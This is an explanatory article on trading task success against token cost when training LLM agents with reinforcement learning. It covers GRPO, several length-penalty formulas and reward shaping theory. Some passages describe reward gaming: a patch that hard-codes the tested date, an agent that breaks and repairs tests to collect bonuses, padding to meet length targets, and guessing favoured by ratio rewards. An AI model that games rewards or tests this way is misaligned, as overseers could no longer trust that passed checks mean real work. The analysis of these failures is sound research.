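# Trading task success against token cost in the reinforcement learning of LLM agents, and how such rewards are gamed

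## What the reward measures and why token cost enters it

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward is usually 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise. Since early 2025, many developers have added a penalty for the amount of text an attempt uses, because models trained on success alone often become expensive to run.

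### Tokens, agents and the verifier

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It generates one token at a time, each depending on the prompt and everything generated so far, until it produces a special end-of-sequence token (Arora and Zanette, 2025, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*). Reasoning models generate a long chain of thought before the answer, and those tokens take as much computation to generate as any others.

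An agent is a language model that works over several turns, calling tools and reading what they return. Suppose an agent is given a report that a date function crashes on 29 February. It searches the code, opens a file, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error message, edits again and submits a patch. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a typical run of this kind takes 15 to 50 actions. One complete run, from bug report to submission, is called a rollout.

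A verifier then decides whether the rollout counts as a success. For a maths problem, it compares the final answer with the known one. For the date bug, it runs a test suite. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard rule for coding agents, under which a patch succeeds only if it passes every test for that task. The whole attempt receives a single number, and *VeriGate* (2026) points out that this number carries no direct information about which intermediate steps were useful. If the agent read twenty irrelevant files before finding the bug, those twenty turns get the same credit as the fix.

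### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

A reward of 1 means little without a comparison, since on an easy bug nearly every attempt earns it. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. It works in four steps:

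1. The current model produces a group of G rollouts on one task. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; 8 to 16 is common for software tasks.
2. The verifier gives each rollout i a reward rᵢ.
3. The procedure subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).
4. Every token the model generated in rollout i receives the same advantage Aᵢ. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

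The quantity that the update maximises is

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Aᵢ)

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and ρᵢₜ is the probability of token t under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping this ratio to a narrow band around 1 limits how far one batch can move the model. The original version also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

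Suppose four rollouts on the date bug earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, gets about ±0.87; *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.) If only one rollout had succeeded, its advantage would have been +1.73 and each failure's −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four had succeeded or all four had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the task would contribute nothing to the update.

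### Why attempts grow when only success counts

That calculation doesn't include the number of tokens used to reach a success. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that a correct answer earns the same reward at 50 tokens as at 2,000. Indifference to length doesn't by itself make answers longer, so any growth must have another cause.

One reason responses grow longer in training is that longer attempts give an agent more chances to succeed. If an agent runs the tests once more and catches a remaining error, it earns 1 instead of the 0 it would have earned for its first draft. Over many groups, checking receives positive advantages, so training reinforces it along with the tokens it uses. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with rewards for accuracy and answer format only. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports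 that the model's average response length rose steadily through training while its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, went from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the developers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training, accuracy and length both jumped. This is decent evidence that the extra room was useful on hard problems, but it doesn't show that every added token was useful.

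The other push comes from the factor 1/|oᵢ| in the formula, which averages the loss over each response's tokens separately. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this averaging dilutes the penalty on long wrong answers. The example below illustrates the arithmetic by assigning lengths to the four rollouts on the date bug. Its weights are in hundred-thousandths and apply at the start of an update, when ρ is 1.

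| Rollout | Tests | Tokens generated | Advantage | Weight per token, averaging within each response | Weight per token, averaging over all tokens in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 2,000 | +1 | +12.5 | +5 |
| B | pass | 8,000 | +1 | +3.1 | +5 |
| C | fail | 2,000 | −1 | −12.5 | −5 |
| D | fail | 8,000 | −1 | −3.1 | −5 |

With averaging inside each response, the update discourages each token of the long failure D only a quarter as strongly as each token of the short failure C. Among successes, it reinforces each token of the short response more strongly. The model therefore tends towards short correct answers and long wrong ones. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. Responses lengthened under both methods while the reward was rising. They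 kept lengthening under GRPO after the reward gains had slowed, but Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) agrees that the pressure is toward longer responses but disputes the explanation. It argues that a longer response has a larger divisor but also more terms in the sum. It attributes the pressure to the end-of-sequence token instead. When a response has a negative advantage, making that token less probable reduces the loss, and a model that is less likely to stop writes more. The paper's most telling experiment used PPO on four olympiad problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved, so every attempt earned the same reward of −0.5. The loss fell as the responses grew. Four problems is very few, but better problem-solving can't explain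 the link between loss and length, because the model never solved any of them.

It is less clear how much the averaging matters in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that mostly correct groups push responses to be shorter and mostly wrong groups push them to be longer, and concludes that the net effect in GRPO is minor because the two roughly balance. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most reinforcement-learning libraries now average over all the tokens in a group, as in the table's last column. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that this token-level loss consistently gave longer responses than GRPO's loss, without necessarily improving accuracy, whereas removing dilution should by itself have made responses shorter. One possible reason is that when every token has equal weight, the long success B in the table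 has four times as much total influence on the update as the short success A. It is worth checking which average the training library uses before adding a length penalty, since the average may already affect length.

Training with success-only rewards often increases token use, but not always. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), every trained model stayed between 433 and 557 tokens on a set of maths problems, compared with 466 for the untrained model. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that median response length fell. Some early responses were repetitive and ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, so shorter ones may have been more likely to finish. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that length fell to nearly zero under plain GRPO in one experiment. A plausible explanation is that success-only training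 lengthens attempts when extra work helps on hard tasks, and shortens them when the starting model rambles and the token limit is tight, or when it does as well without reasoning. Software agents seem to use more tokens after such training. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, plain GRPO raised average use from 4.5 million to 6.8 million tokens per task.

### What the extra tokens cost

Agents' token counts reach the millions because each turn sends the whole history back through the model, so a file opened in the third turn counts again in every later turn. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on the 500 real software issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Agentic coding took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single round of reasoning about code and about 1,200 times as many as a multi-turn chat about it.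 Input tokens, the text the model reads, made up most of the cost even where providers discounted repeated text.

Higher-cost runs were not reliably more successful. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs showed more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Problem difficulty can't explain this pattern, because the comparison is between runs on the same problem. But the mistakes could be causing the higher cost, since an agent that has taken a wrong turn keeps going and uses more tokens. Caution about causation also applies to the finding by Fatemi and colleagues that one small reasoning model's correct answers on a maths benchmark averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. Hard problems produce both long answers and wrong ones, so shortening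 the long answers would not necessarily have made them right.

Users pay for failed attempts too, and the bills are now large enough to change company policy. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, reports that Uber capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, and that Amazon and Meta dropped internal leaderboards that ranked staff by AI use. Arora and Zanette also cite waiting time and carbon emissions as reasons to use fewer tokens. Researchers call long, redundant reasoning "overthinking", and Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, note that it raises cost even on trivial questions. Their survey finds that extremely long reasoning does not consistently improve accuracy, and that the best length varies by task.

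### Two proxies in one reward

The obvious remedy is to penalise token use in the reward, most simply by subtracting a small fixed amount for every token. Adding terms beyond task success to steer what the model learns is called reward shaping. The total reward is then a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what the designer wants. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

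Gaming, or reward hacking, in reinforcement learning occurs when the model raises the measured reward in a way that does not serve the designer's purpose, or harms it. Fatemi and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from the length growth they studied, because that growth follows from how the loss turns rewards into updates and exploits no flaw in the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a closer case, in which the reward came from a checklist of items that a good answer should contain. Over training, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as they satisfied more of the items. Longer answers also made more claims, each with some chance of being false. The link is a correlation, but it is consistent with Goodhart's law.

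A reward that combines success and token cost contains two proxies, one of which is the verifier's result, used as a proxy for the quality of the solution. Rule-based checks are harder to exploit than learned ones, and DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking at scale. But a test suite covers only the cases its authors thought to test. A patch for the date bug that returns a hard-coded result for the one date in the tests earns the same success score of 1 as a patch that handles leap years properly.

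The reward uses token count as a proxy for cost, so what it measures depends on which tokens the designer counts. Lee and colleagues count the tokens in the chain of thought, which is reasonable for a model that answers a maths problem in a single response. Li and colleagues count everything the agent reads and generates over all turns. Neither count directly measures money, since providers charge different prices for input, output and repeated text, or waiting time. An agent that shortens its reasoning but opens the same large file five times would have a lower chain-of-thought count but cost more to run.

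## Ways of combining success and token cost in one reward

Published formulas for combining a token penalty with the verifier's result differ mainly in how much one more token lowers the reward and in whether they also penalize failed attempts. Researchers have tested most of them on maths problems that a model answers in a single response. In the formulas below, n is the length of that response in tokens, and s is 1 if the verifier passes it and 0 if not.

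### A fixed price per token

Linear subtraction takes the same amount off for every token:

R = s − λn

The token penalty λ sets the exchange rate between tokens and success. At 0.02 per thousand tokens, using another thousand increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than two percentage points. The best argument for this formula is that it is easy to reason about, because the rate is the same for the first thousand tokens as for the twentieth.

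*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) adapts the length term to each question by comparing the accuracy of shorter and longer reasoning on it. If shorter reasoning is more accurate, the reward is s − n/n_max, where n_max is the maximum reasoning length in training. If longer reasoning is more accurate, the reward is s + n/n_max, and if the two are equally accurate, it is s. Dividing by n_max keeps the length term between 0 and 1, so a correct response never scores below a wrong one on the same question.

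That guarantee applies when comparing two responses, but not when comparing two policies, meaning how models behave across all their attempts. Suppose n_max is 20,000 and a model solves 80% of problems but always uses all 20,000 tokens. If the reward subtracts n/n_max on every question, this model averages 0.80 − 1.00 = −0.20, while a model that gives up at once earns about 0. *To Think or Not to Think* partly avoids the problem by dropping the penalty where longer reasoning is more accurate, so a designer who copies the subtraction without this exception loses that protection.

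Linear subtraction also penalizes failed attempts for their length. If all four attempts at the date bug fail, their rewards differ only by length, and GRPO gives the shortest failure a positive advantage. This is defensible when the agent will never solve the task, since users pay for failed attempts too. But on a hard task that the agent could learn to solve, it discourages longer attempts that might have succeeded.

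### A charge on successes only

Applying the token penalty only to successful attempts avoids rewarding short failures. The simplest version of this reward is s × (1 − γn), where s is success, n is the number of tokens, and γ is a small penalty per token. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) sets out this formula and finds that naively mixing a length penalty with correctness often lowers performance. One of the two causes it identifies is that the penalty does not match the difficulty of the problem. A solution to a hard problem that needs 20,000 tokens is penalized ten times as much as a solution to an easy one that needs 2,000, even if neither wastes any tokens.

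Arora and Zanette deal with this by comparing each correct response only with other correct responses to the same prompt:

R = s × (1 − α × σ((n − mean) / std))

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the lengths of the correct responses. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0. The penalty weight α is between 0 and 1.

In the date-bug group, the two successes took 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. The mean is 5,000 and the standard deviation 3,000, so their standardised lengths are −1 and +1. With α at 0.2, the short success earns 0.946, the long one 0.854 and each failure 0. GRPO's formula would turn these rewards into advantages of +1.10 for the short success, +0.89 for the long one and −1.00 for each failure, so the long success would be reinforced almost as strongly as the short one.

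At the mean length in this group, another thousand tokens lowers the reward by about 0.017. The sigmoid flattens towards its ends, so at three standard deviations above the mean, the same thousand tokens lowers it by less than a fifth of that. This stops one rambling response from dominating the group, but modestly shortening a very long response then raises its reward only slightly.

Standardising has two side effects. First, if the two successes had taken 4,990 and 5,010 tokens, their standardised lengths would again have been −1 and +1, and the formula would have penalised a difference of 20 tokens as heavily as one of 6,000. Second, because each model's responses are compared with one another, a model whose correct answers all take 20,000 tokens receives the same average penalty as one whose correct answers all take 5,000. A rising reward curve therefore doesn't show that responses are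 getting shorter, so the designer has to track token counts separately.

Since α is below 1 and the sigmoid never exceeds 1, every correct response earns more than every wrong one. Arora and Zanette also prove that the best policy under a reward of this kind has perfect accuracy, assuming that every prompt has at least one correct response and that the model can learn to give any response with any probability. That policy always gives the shortest correct response. But real models can't pick out the correct response in advance. They often have to use more tokens to improve their odds, so a strong enough penalty can favour a shorter and less accurate policy. Arora and Zanette's experiments fit this, since accuracy fell most at their highest α, 0.4.

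A length penalty applied only to correct responses does nothing to discourage long failures. *ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalises them too. It standardises length over the whole group, correct or not, and applies tanh to get an efficiency score between −1 and 1, which is positive for shorter-than-average responses. A correct response earns 1 plus 0.3 times this score. A wrong one earns 0.1 if it is shorter than average and loses up to 0.3 if it is longer. This restores some of the incentive to produce short failures, because in a group of failures the long ones now rank below the rest. The incentive is weaker than under linear subtraction, since a failure that is already shorter than average gains nothing more by getting even shorter.

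### A hard cap

A cap changes no weights at all. The trainer cuts each response off at L tokens and asks the verifier to judge what remains:

R = 1 if the first L tokens contain a correct final answer, and 0 otherwise

With a token cap, length doesn't affect the reward until the response reaches the cap, where one more token can forfeit the whole reward. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained three reasoning models this way on 2,470 competition problems and stated the limit in each model's prompt. DLER, another training recipe, also relies on truncation. The method is appealingly simple because the designer has no penalty weight to tune and the reward stays binary.

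However, if the cap is so tight that every response in a group exceeds it, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from that group. Hou and colleagues therefore lowered the cap in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. After each stage, they considered the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) that kept at least 90% of the original accuracy on a validation set, and continued training from the one with the shortest responses.

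| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8% | 57.4% | 10,355 | 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7% | 63.2% | 5,914 | 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% | 82.4% | 8,763 | 4,494 |

These are averages over four maths benchmarks after all three stages. The model in the first row gave shorter responses without losing accuracy, but it had never had reinforcement learning before, so ordinary training gains may have hidden a loss from the cap. DeepScaleR, the same model after earlier reinforcement learning, lost 2.5 points. The staged schedule helped the two small models. For the first, going straight to the 2,000-token cap gave similar accuracy (56.9%) but longer responses (4,650 tokens), though the three stages presumably also involved more training. Staging did not help QwQ-32B recover its lost accuracy.

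A model trained under a token cap can exceed that cap once the limit is raised, so the cap doesn't predict the cost of deployment. After training under a final cap of 2,000 tokens, the first model averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME problems when tested with a limit of 32,768. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model kept its ability to reason at length on hard problems.

Some designers reduce the reward gradually once a response exceeds the token budget, so that a response slightly over budget scores slightly less instead of scoring the same as a wrong answer. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), which trains models to reason about video, gives the maximum length reward up to 1,596 tokens and reduces it linearly from there to 4,096. This is meant to avoid the instability that abrupt drops in reward can cause.

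### A requested length

None of the formulas so far lets a user choose the length of a particular answer. Arora and Zanette list this among the limitations of theirs, since α moves the overall cost without fixing any length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the length into the prompt instead, with an instruction to think for a stated number of tokens. The reward then charges for missing the target in either direction:

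R = s − α × |n_target − n|

The penalty α is 0.0003 per token, so a response 1,000 tokens from its target loses 0.3. Training targets ranged from 100 to 4,000 tokens.

Below the target length, this formula rewards the model for writing more. Suppose the prompt specifies 4,000 tokens and the model solves the problem in 1,500. Stopping there gives a reward of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, while adding 2,500 tokens of padding that leave the answer correct gives 1. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that the reward pushes the model towards the prescribed length even when fewer tokens would do. A correct answer can also score below a wrong one. If the prompt specifies 100 tokens, a correct answer of 3,500 tokens scores −0.02 and a wrong answer of exactly 100 tokens scores 0.

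Their second formula treats the target as a maximum:

R = s × clip(α × (n_target − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003, a correct response receives 0.5 at exactly the token limit, 1 if it is at least 1,667 tokens under, and 0 if it is at least 1,667 tokens over. Wrong answers always receive 0, and padding a response never raises its reward.

Maximum targets worked better than exact ones. On maths benchmarks, the model trained on exact targets scored about one percentage point lower than a comparable model trained without targets. The model trained on maximum targets matched that comparable model and often used fewer tokens than the exact version, sometimes only half as many. Both beat S1, a method that forces a model to stop or continue at a set length, by 20 to 25 points at budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens.

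Length control was good on average but looser for individual answers. The exact version's mean error on maths was about 3%, but overshoots and undershoots cancel in that figure. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancelling, was about 18%. On general reasoning and knowledge questions, the mean error was 20 to 40%. Requesting a length suits services where users pick a budget for each query. It suits automatic training of agents less well, because somebody has to know a sensible length before the work starts.

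*Train Long, Think Short* (2025) uses a related length reward, which peaks at a target that changes over training and falls off on both sides, reaching zero at twice the target. Like the exact-length formula, it rewards the model for using up the budget.

### A charge after the first correct answer

Reasoning models often reach the right answer and then go on checking it. Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, charge only for that last part. Their penalty is the share of a correct response's tokens that come after the first appearance of the correct answer, multiplied by a weight that they set to 1. If m is the number of tokens up to that first appearance, and leaving aside a reward for correct formatting, the formula reduces to

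R = s × m/n

A response that first states the right answer at token 3,000 and stops at token 4,000 earns 0.75. One that states a wrong answer at token 1,000, then corrects it and ends at token 3,000 earns the full 1. Tokens used before reaching the right answer do not lower the reward, so the model is not penalized for searching longer on hard problems or for correcting itself.

The weakness of m/n is that it depends on where the answer appears. If the model adds 1,000 tokens of padding before the answer in the first example, m/n rises from 0.75 to 0.80, so a longer response earns more. A model can also avoid the penalty entirely by doing all its checking before it writes the answer. An early lucky guess lowers the reward. Rakotonirina and colleagues find the first correct answer by matching text, which doesn't distinguish a tentative "perhaps 40" at token 300 from a conclusion. If the model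 then spends 2,700 tokens proving that 40 is right, it earns 0.1. For coding agents, no single phrase states the answer, so a designer would have to run the verifier after every edit to find m.

The paper compares this charge with several others on Qwen3-8B, over seven benchmarks in maths, science, code and other subjects. Its summary score measures accuracy across increasing token limits, so higher is better. The full method scored 76.6, against 72.7 for a hard cap of 8,000 tokens, 71.6 for a soft cap and 70.5 for a penalty scaled between the shortest and longest responses in each group. The untrained model scored 71.6.

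Much of that lead seems to come from something other than the reward. The full method first fine-tunes the model on reasoning traces with the closing summary removed, a step the paper doesn't describe for the other penalties. With reinforcement learning alone, the penalty on tokens after the first correct answer scored 73.2, barely above the hard cap. It reduced average length from 8,295 to 6,303 tokens and accuracy from 69.9% to 68.8%. On the code benchmark, the hard and soft caps beat one of the paper's two full versions on both accuracy and length.

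### Success divided by tokens

A ratio looks like the natural measure of efficiency:

R = s / n

Dividing success by token count requires no token price or weight, but it rewards each saved token much more when the response is already short. With tokens counted in thousands, shortening a correct answer from 20,000 tokens to 5,000 raises the ratio from 0.05 to 0.20, while shortening one from 400 tokens to 200 raises it from 2.5 to 5.

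*Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025) uses a ratio more cautiously, to select which responses to learn from but not to set how strongly to reinforce them. In its method, Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), the model produces 16 responses to each problem. The trainer ranks them by reward divided by length ("token efficiency") and keeps the top 8. It then calculates advantages among those 8 from the ordinary reward and gives the other 8 an advantage of zero.

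The ordinary reward runs from −1 to 1, so wrong answers normally have negative scores. A reward of −1 at 200 tokens gives a ratio of −5 per thousand tokens, while −1 at 20,000 tokens gives only −0.05. Short wrong answers therefore rank last and are discarded, while some long wrong answers are kept and receive the steepest penalties. The model gains nothing from quick guesses, but the update doesn't penalize the discarded ones.

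Shrivastava and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4-reasoning for 100 steps. Over five benchmarks, token-efficiency selection averaged 71.7% accuracy at 10,200 tokens, compared with 72.1% at 13,000 for plain GRPO. They report this as a 79.5% cut in length inflation, which is the number of tokens GRPO adds to the starting model's 9,500. The whole response is about 22% shorter. Keeping the 8 shortest of 16 responses saved fewer tokens, averaging 12,000, and scored 73.4%, though none of the accuracy differences from GRPO was statistically significant.

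The underlying reward in both runs already penalised long correct answers, yet responses still grew under plain GRPO, so selection curbed growth that this particular penalty had not. Selection requires extra computation in training, because it discards half the responses, and it makes progress more variable. The authors suspect that long correct and long wrong responses share many passages, which then receive conflicting signals.

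### Three policies under each formula

The formulas can rank two models differently. For simplicity, suppose each policy's token use is the same on every attempt. Policy A solves 60% of tasks with 5,000 tokens per attempt, policy B solves 80% with 20,000, and a policy that guesses solves 10% with 200.

| Reward | A | B | Guesser | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 | B |
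| Linear subtraction, 0.02 per thousand tokens | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.096 | A |
| Correct-only linear charge, 0.02 per thousand tokens | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.0996 | A |
| Correct-only sigmoid multiplier, α = 0.2 | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0.64 to 0.80 | 0.08 to 0.10 | B |
| Hard cap at 16,000 tokens | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | A |
| Hard cap at 4,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | Guesser |
| Exact request for 5,000 tokens, α = 0.0003 | 0.60 | −3.70 | −1.34 | A |
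| Charge after the first correct answer, if every success stops there | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 | B |
| Success per thousand tokens | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.50 | Guesser |
| Reward per thousand tokens, with failures scored −1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −4.00 | A |

Whether A or B should score higher depends on how much a solved task is worth. B uses 15,000 more tokens than A and raises success by 20 percentage points, or about 1.3 points per thousand extra tokens. Under linear subtraction, B scores highest when the penalty is below 0.0133 per thousand tokens, A scores highest between 0.0133 and about 0.104, and the guesser scores highest above that. The designer can therefore see how far the penalty is from producing a bad outcome, at least when the success rates are known.

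The sigmoid multiplier can remove at most a fraction α of the reward for success. With α at 0.2, B always earns at least 0.64 and A at most 0.60, whatever their lengths. This makes it a conservative choice for someone who cares mainly about success, but a poor one for someone who needs B's cost to count in full, because B would still score higher than A at 200,000 tokens.

A guesser should not win under any sensible reward, but it wins under both the 4,000-token cap and success per thousand tokens. The cap fails because its limit is badly chosen, and a staged cap gives A and B time to shorten their work before the limit affects them. Success per thousand tokens has no setting to correct. Even a guesser that solved only 3% of tasks at 200 tokens would score 0.15 and beat A. A ratio used directly as a reward can therefore favour a model that guesses instead of working through the task.

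Scoring failures at −1 removes the guesser's advantage, but it also shows that a ratio's ranking depends on how outcomes are scored. Adding the same constant to every reward before dividing can reverse the ranking. Under linear subtraction, the constant never changes the ranking, and GRPO removes it anyway when it subtracts the group mean. Squaring accuracy before dividing, as in one evaluation score that Zhu and Li describe, puts A ahead of the guesser by 0.072 to 0.05, but a guesser that needed only 100 tokens would score 0.10 and rank above A again.

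### Why a token charge changes the best policy

Every term added to a reward is one more thing that a model can game. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts an early example, in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Similarly, a coding agent that earned a bonus each time a failing test began to pass could keep breaking and repairing the same test until the attempt ended.

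Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping that is free of this risk. The designer assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to every state. For a language model, the state is all the text so far, including what its tools have returned. Each step from state x to the next state x′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The theorem states that every policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and the reverse. It also has a converse: without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of shaping may change the best policy.

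The proof uses the value of an action, which is the total reward the model can expect if it takes that action and behaves as well as possible afterwards. Potential-based shaping lowers the value of every action available in state x by the same amount, Φ(x), so the order of the actions doesn't change. In the coding example, Φ could be the share of tests that pass. Repairing a test would then earn a bonus and breaking it would incur an equal penalty, so a cycle of breaking and repairing would earn nothing.

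The theorem does not apply to a token penalty, even though the penalty can be written in this form. With γ = 1 and the potential Φ = −λn, where n is the number of tokens so far and λ is the penalty per token, each new token lowers the potential by λ. This gives F = −λ, the same penalty as in linear subtraction. If the theorem applied, penalizing tokens could never change which policy is best, and there would be no point in doing it.

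It doesn't apply because attempts end, and they end at different potentials. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extra rewards over a whole attempt from its first state x₀ to its last state x_N. Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so without discounting the sum is

Φ(x_N) − Φ(x₀)

The final potential can affect which attempt at a task the learner prefers, but the starting potential can't, because it is the same for every attempt. In Grześ's example, one end state has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the shaped rewards for entering them are 110 and 1,000, so the learner prefers the worthless state. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends. When γ is 1, any value shared by all end states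 would also work.

For a token charge, the final potential is −λ times the total length. At 0.02 per thousand tokens, A's attempts end at −0.10 and B's at −0.40. These amounts move A ahead of B in the table. The charge changes the best policy by design. Satisfying the theorem would require adding the whole charge back at the end of every attempt, and length would then no longer matter.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that keep an estimate of each action's value, potential-based shaping produces the same updates as changing the initial estimates. Shaping gives the learner a head start without changing its goal, whereas a token penalty changes the goal. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a length penalty is harmless. A small enough penalty weight may still leave the most successful policy ranked first, as any weight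 below 0.0133 does for B, but that depends on which policies the model can learn and how much each extra token raises success.

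## Setting the strength of the penalty

### The token price as an exchange rate

Policy B uses 15,000 more tokens than policy A and its success rate is 20 percentage points higher, so under a linear penalty the two earn equal reward when the penalty λ is about 0.013 per thousand tokens. Whether λ should be above or below that depends on how much a solved task is worth.

A designer who knows how much a solved task is worth can calculate λ by dividing the price of tokens by that value. Suppose a thousand tokens cost $0.02. If a solved task is worth $5, λ is 0.02 / 5 = 0.004 per thousand tokens, and B is the better policy because its extra $0.30 of tokens adds $1.00 of expected value. If a solved task is worth $1, λ is 0.02 and A is better, because the extra $0.30 would add only $0.20.

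Extra tokens usually help less and less, so the penalty also determines when an attempt should stop. Suppose the chance of success after n thousand tokens is 0.9 × (1 − e^(−n/10)). With a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens, it is best to stop at about 22,000 tokens, where the success rate is 80%. With a penalty of 0.02, it is best to stop at about 15,000 tokens, where the success rate is 70%. Few designers know this curve for their own model, so they either fix a target and adjust the penalty during training to meet it, or train several models with different penalties and compare them.

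### Fixing a target and letting the price adjust

One possible target is an accuracy floor. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, minimise the token budget L on the condition that accuracy is at least C. A standard technique turns the condition into a term of the objective:

minimise L + μ × (C − accuracy)

The multiplier μ rises while accuracy is below the floor and falls towards zero once accuracy is above it. It measures how many tokens a unit of accuracy offsets in the objective, so 1/μ acts as the weight of the token penalty relative to accuracy. The penalty therefore weakens when accuracy is too low.

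Gao and colleagues found continuous adjustment impractical, so their method, PALU, sets a separate token cap for each question. PALU lowers the cap if at least 80% of the previous attempts at the question were correct, which means seven out of eight. Otherwise it resets the cap to the maximum of 16,000 tokens. In the main experiment, PALU lowered the cap by the difference in length between the longest correct response and the median one. If these were 9,000 and 5,000 tokens long, the cap would fall by 4,000. The method needs correct responses to vary in length. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that if they were all equally long, setting the cap one token below that length could take accuracy from 100% to zero.

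An accuracy floor suits a designer who can't accept more failures, but it hides how many tokens the last few successes take. On the curve above, the last percentage point takes about 950 tokens with a floor of 80% and about 6,900 with a floor of 89%. The token penalty at which training settles is therefore worth recording.

A designer with a fixed budget can instead set the budget and let training adjust λ. *LACONIC* (2026) sets an average token budget, raises λ when a batch of responses exceeds it, and lowers λ towards zero when a batch is within it. A ceiling stops λ from growing too large. *LEASH* (2025) adjusts its penalty in the same way and reports 60% shorter reasoning on two small models, with competitive accuracy. Zhu and Li describe a method by Su and Cardie that adjusts the penalty weight during training according to the model's accuracy. However, an average budget doesn't limit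 any single attempt. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) makes this objection to constraints on expected cost, since a user's budget usually applies to each request.

### What sweeps of the weight found

The early evidence on choosing a weight comes from Arora and Zanette, who trained two reasoning models at five values of α, the weight in their sigmoid penalty on correct answers. Each run used 3,200 maths problems, eight responses per problem and only 100 training steps. The tests were GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH-500 (harder problems) and AIME 2024. These are the results for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters:

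| α | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.6% | 1,626 | 93.3% | 4,044 | 55.7% | 13,173 |
| 0 | 93.6% | 1,345 | 92.7% | 3,340 | 53.7% | 11,725 |
| 0.05 | 92.7% | 943 | 92.3% | 3,259 | 56.0% | 10,768 |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 813 | 92.1% | 2,824 | 51.3% | 10,893 |
| 0.2 | 88.9% | 249 | 88.3% | 1,978 | 53.3% | 9,209 |
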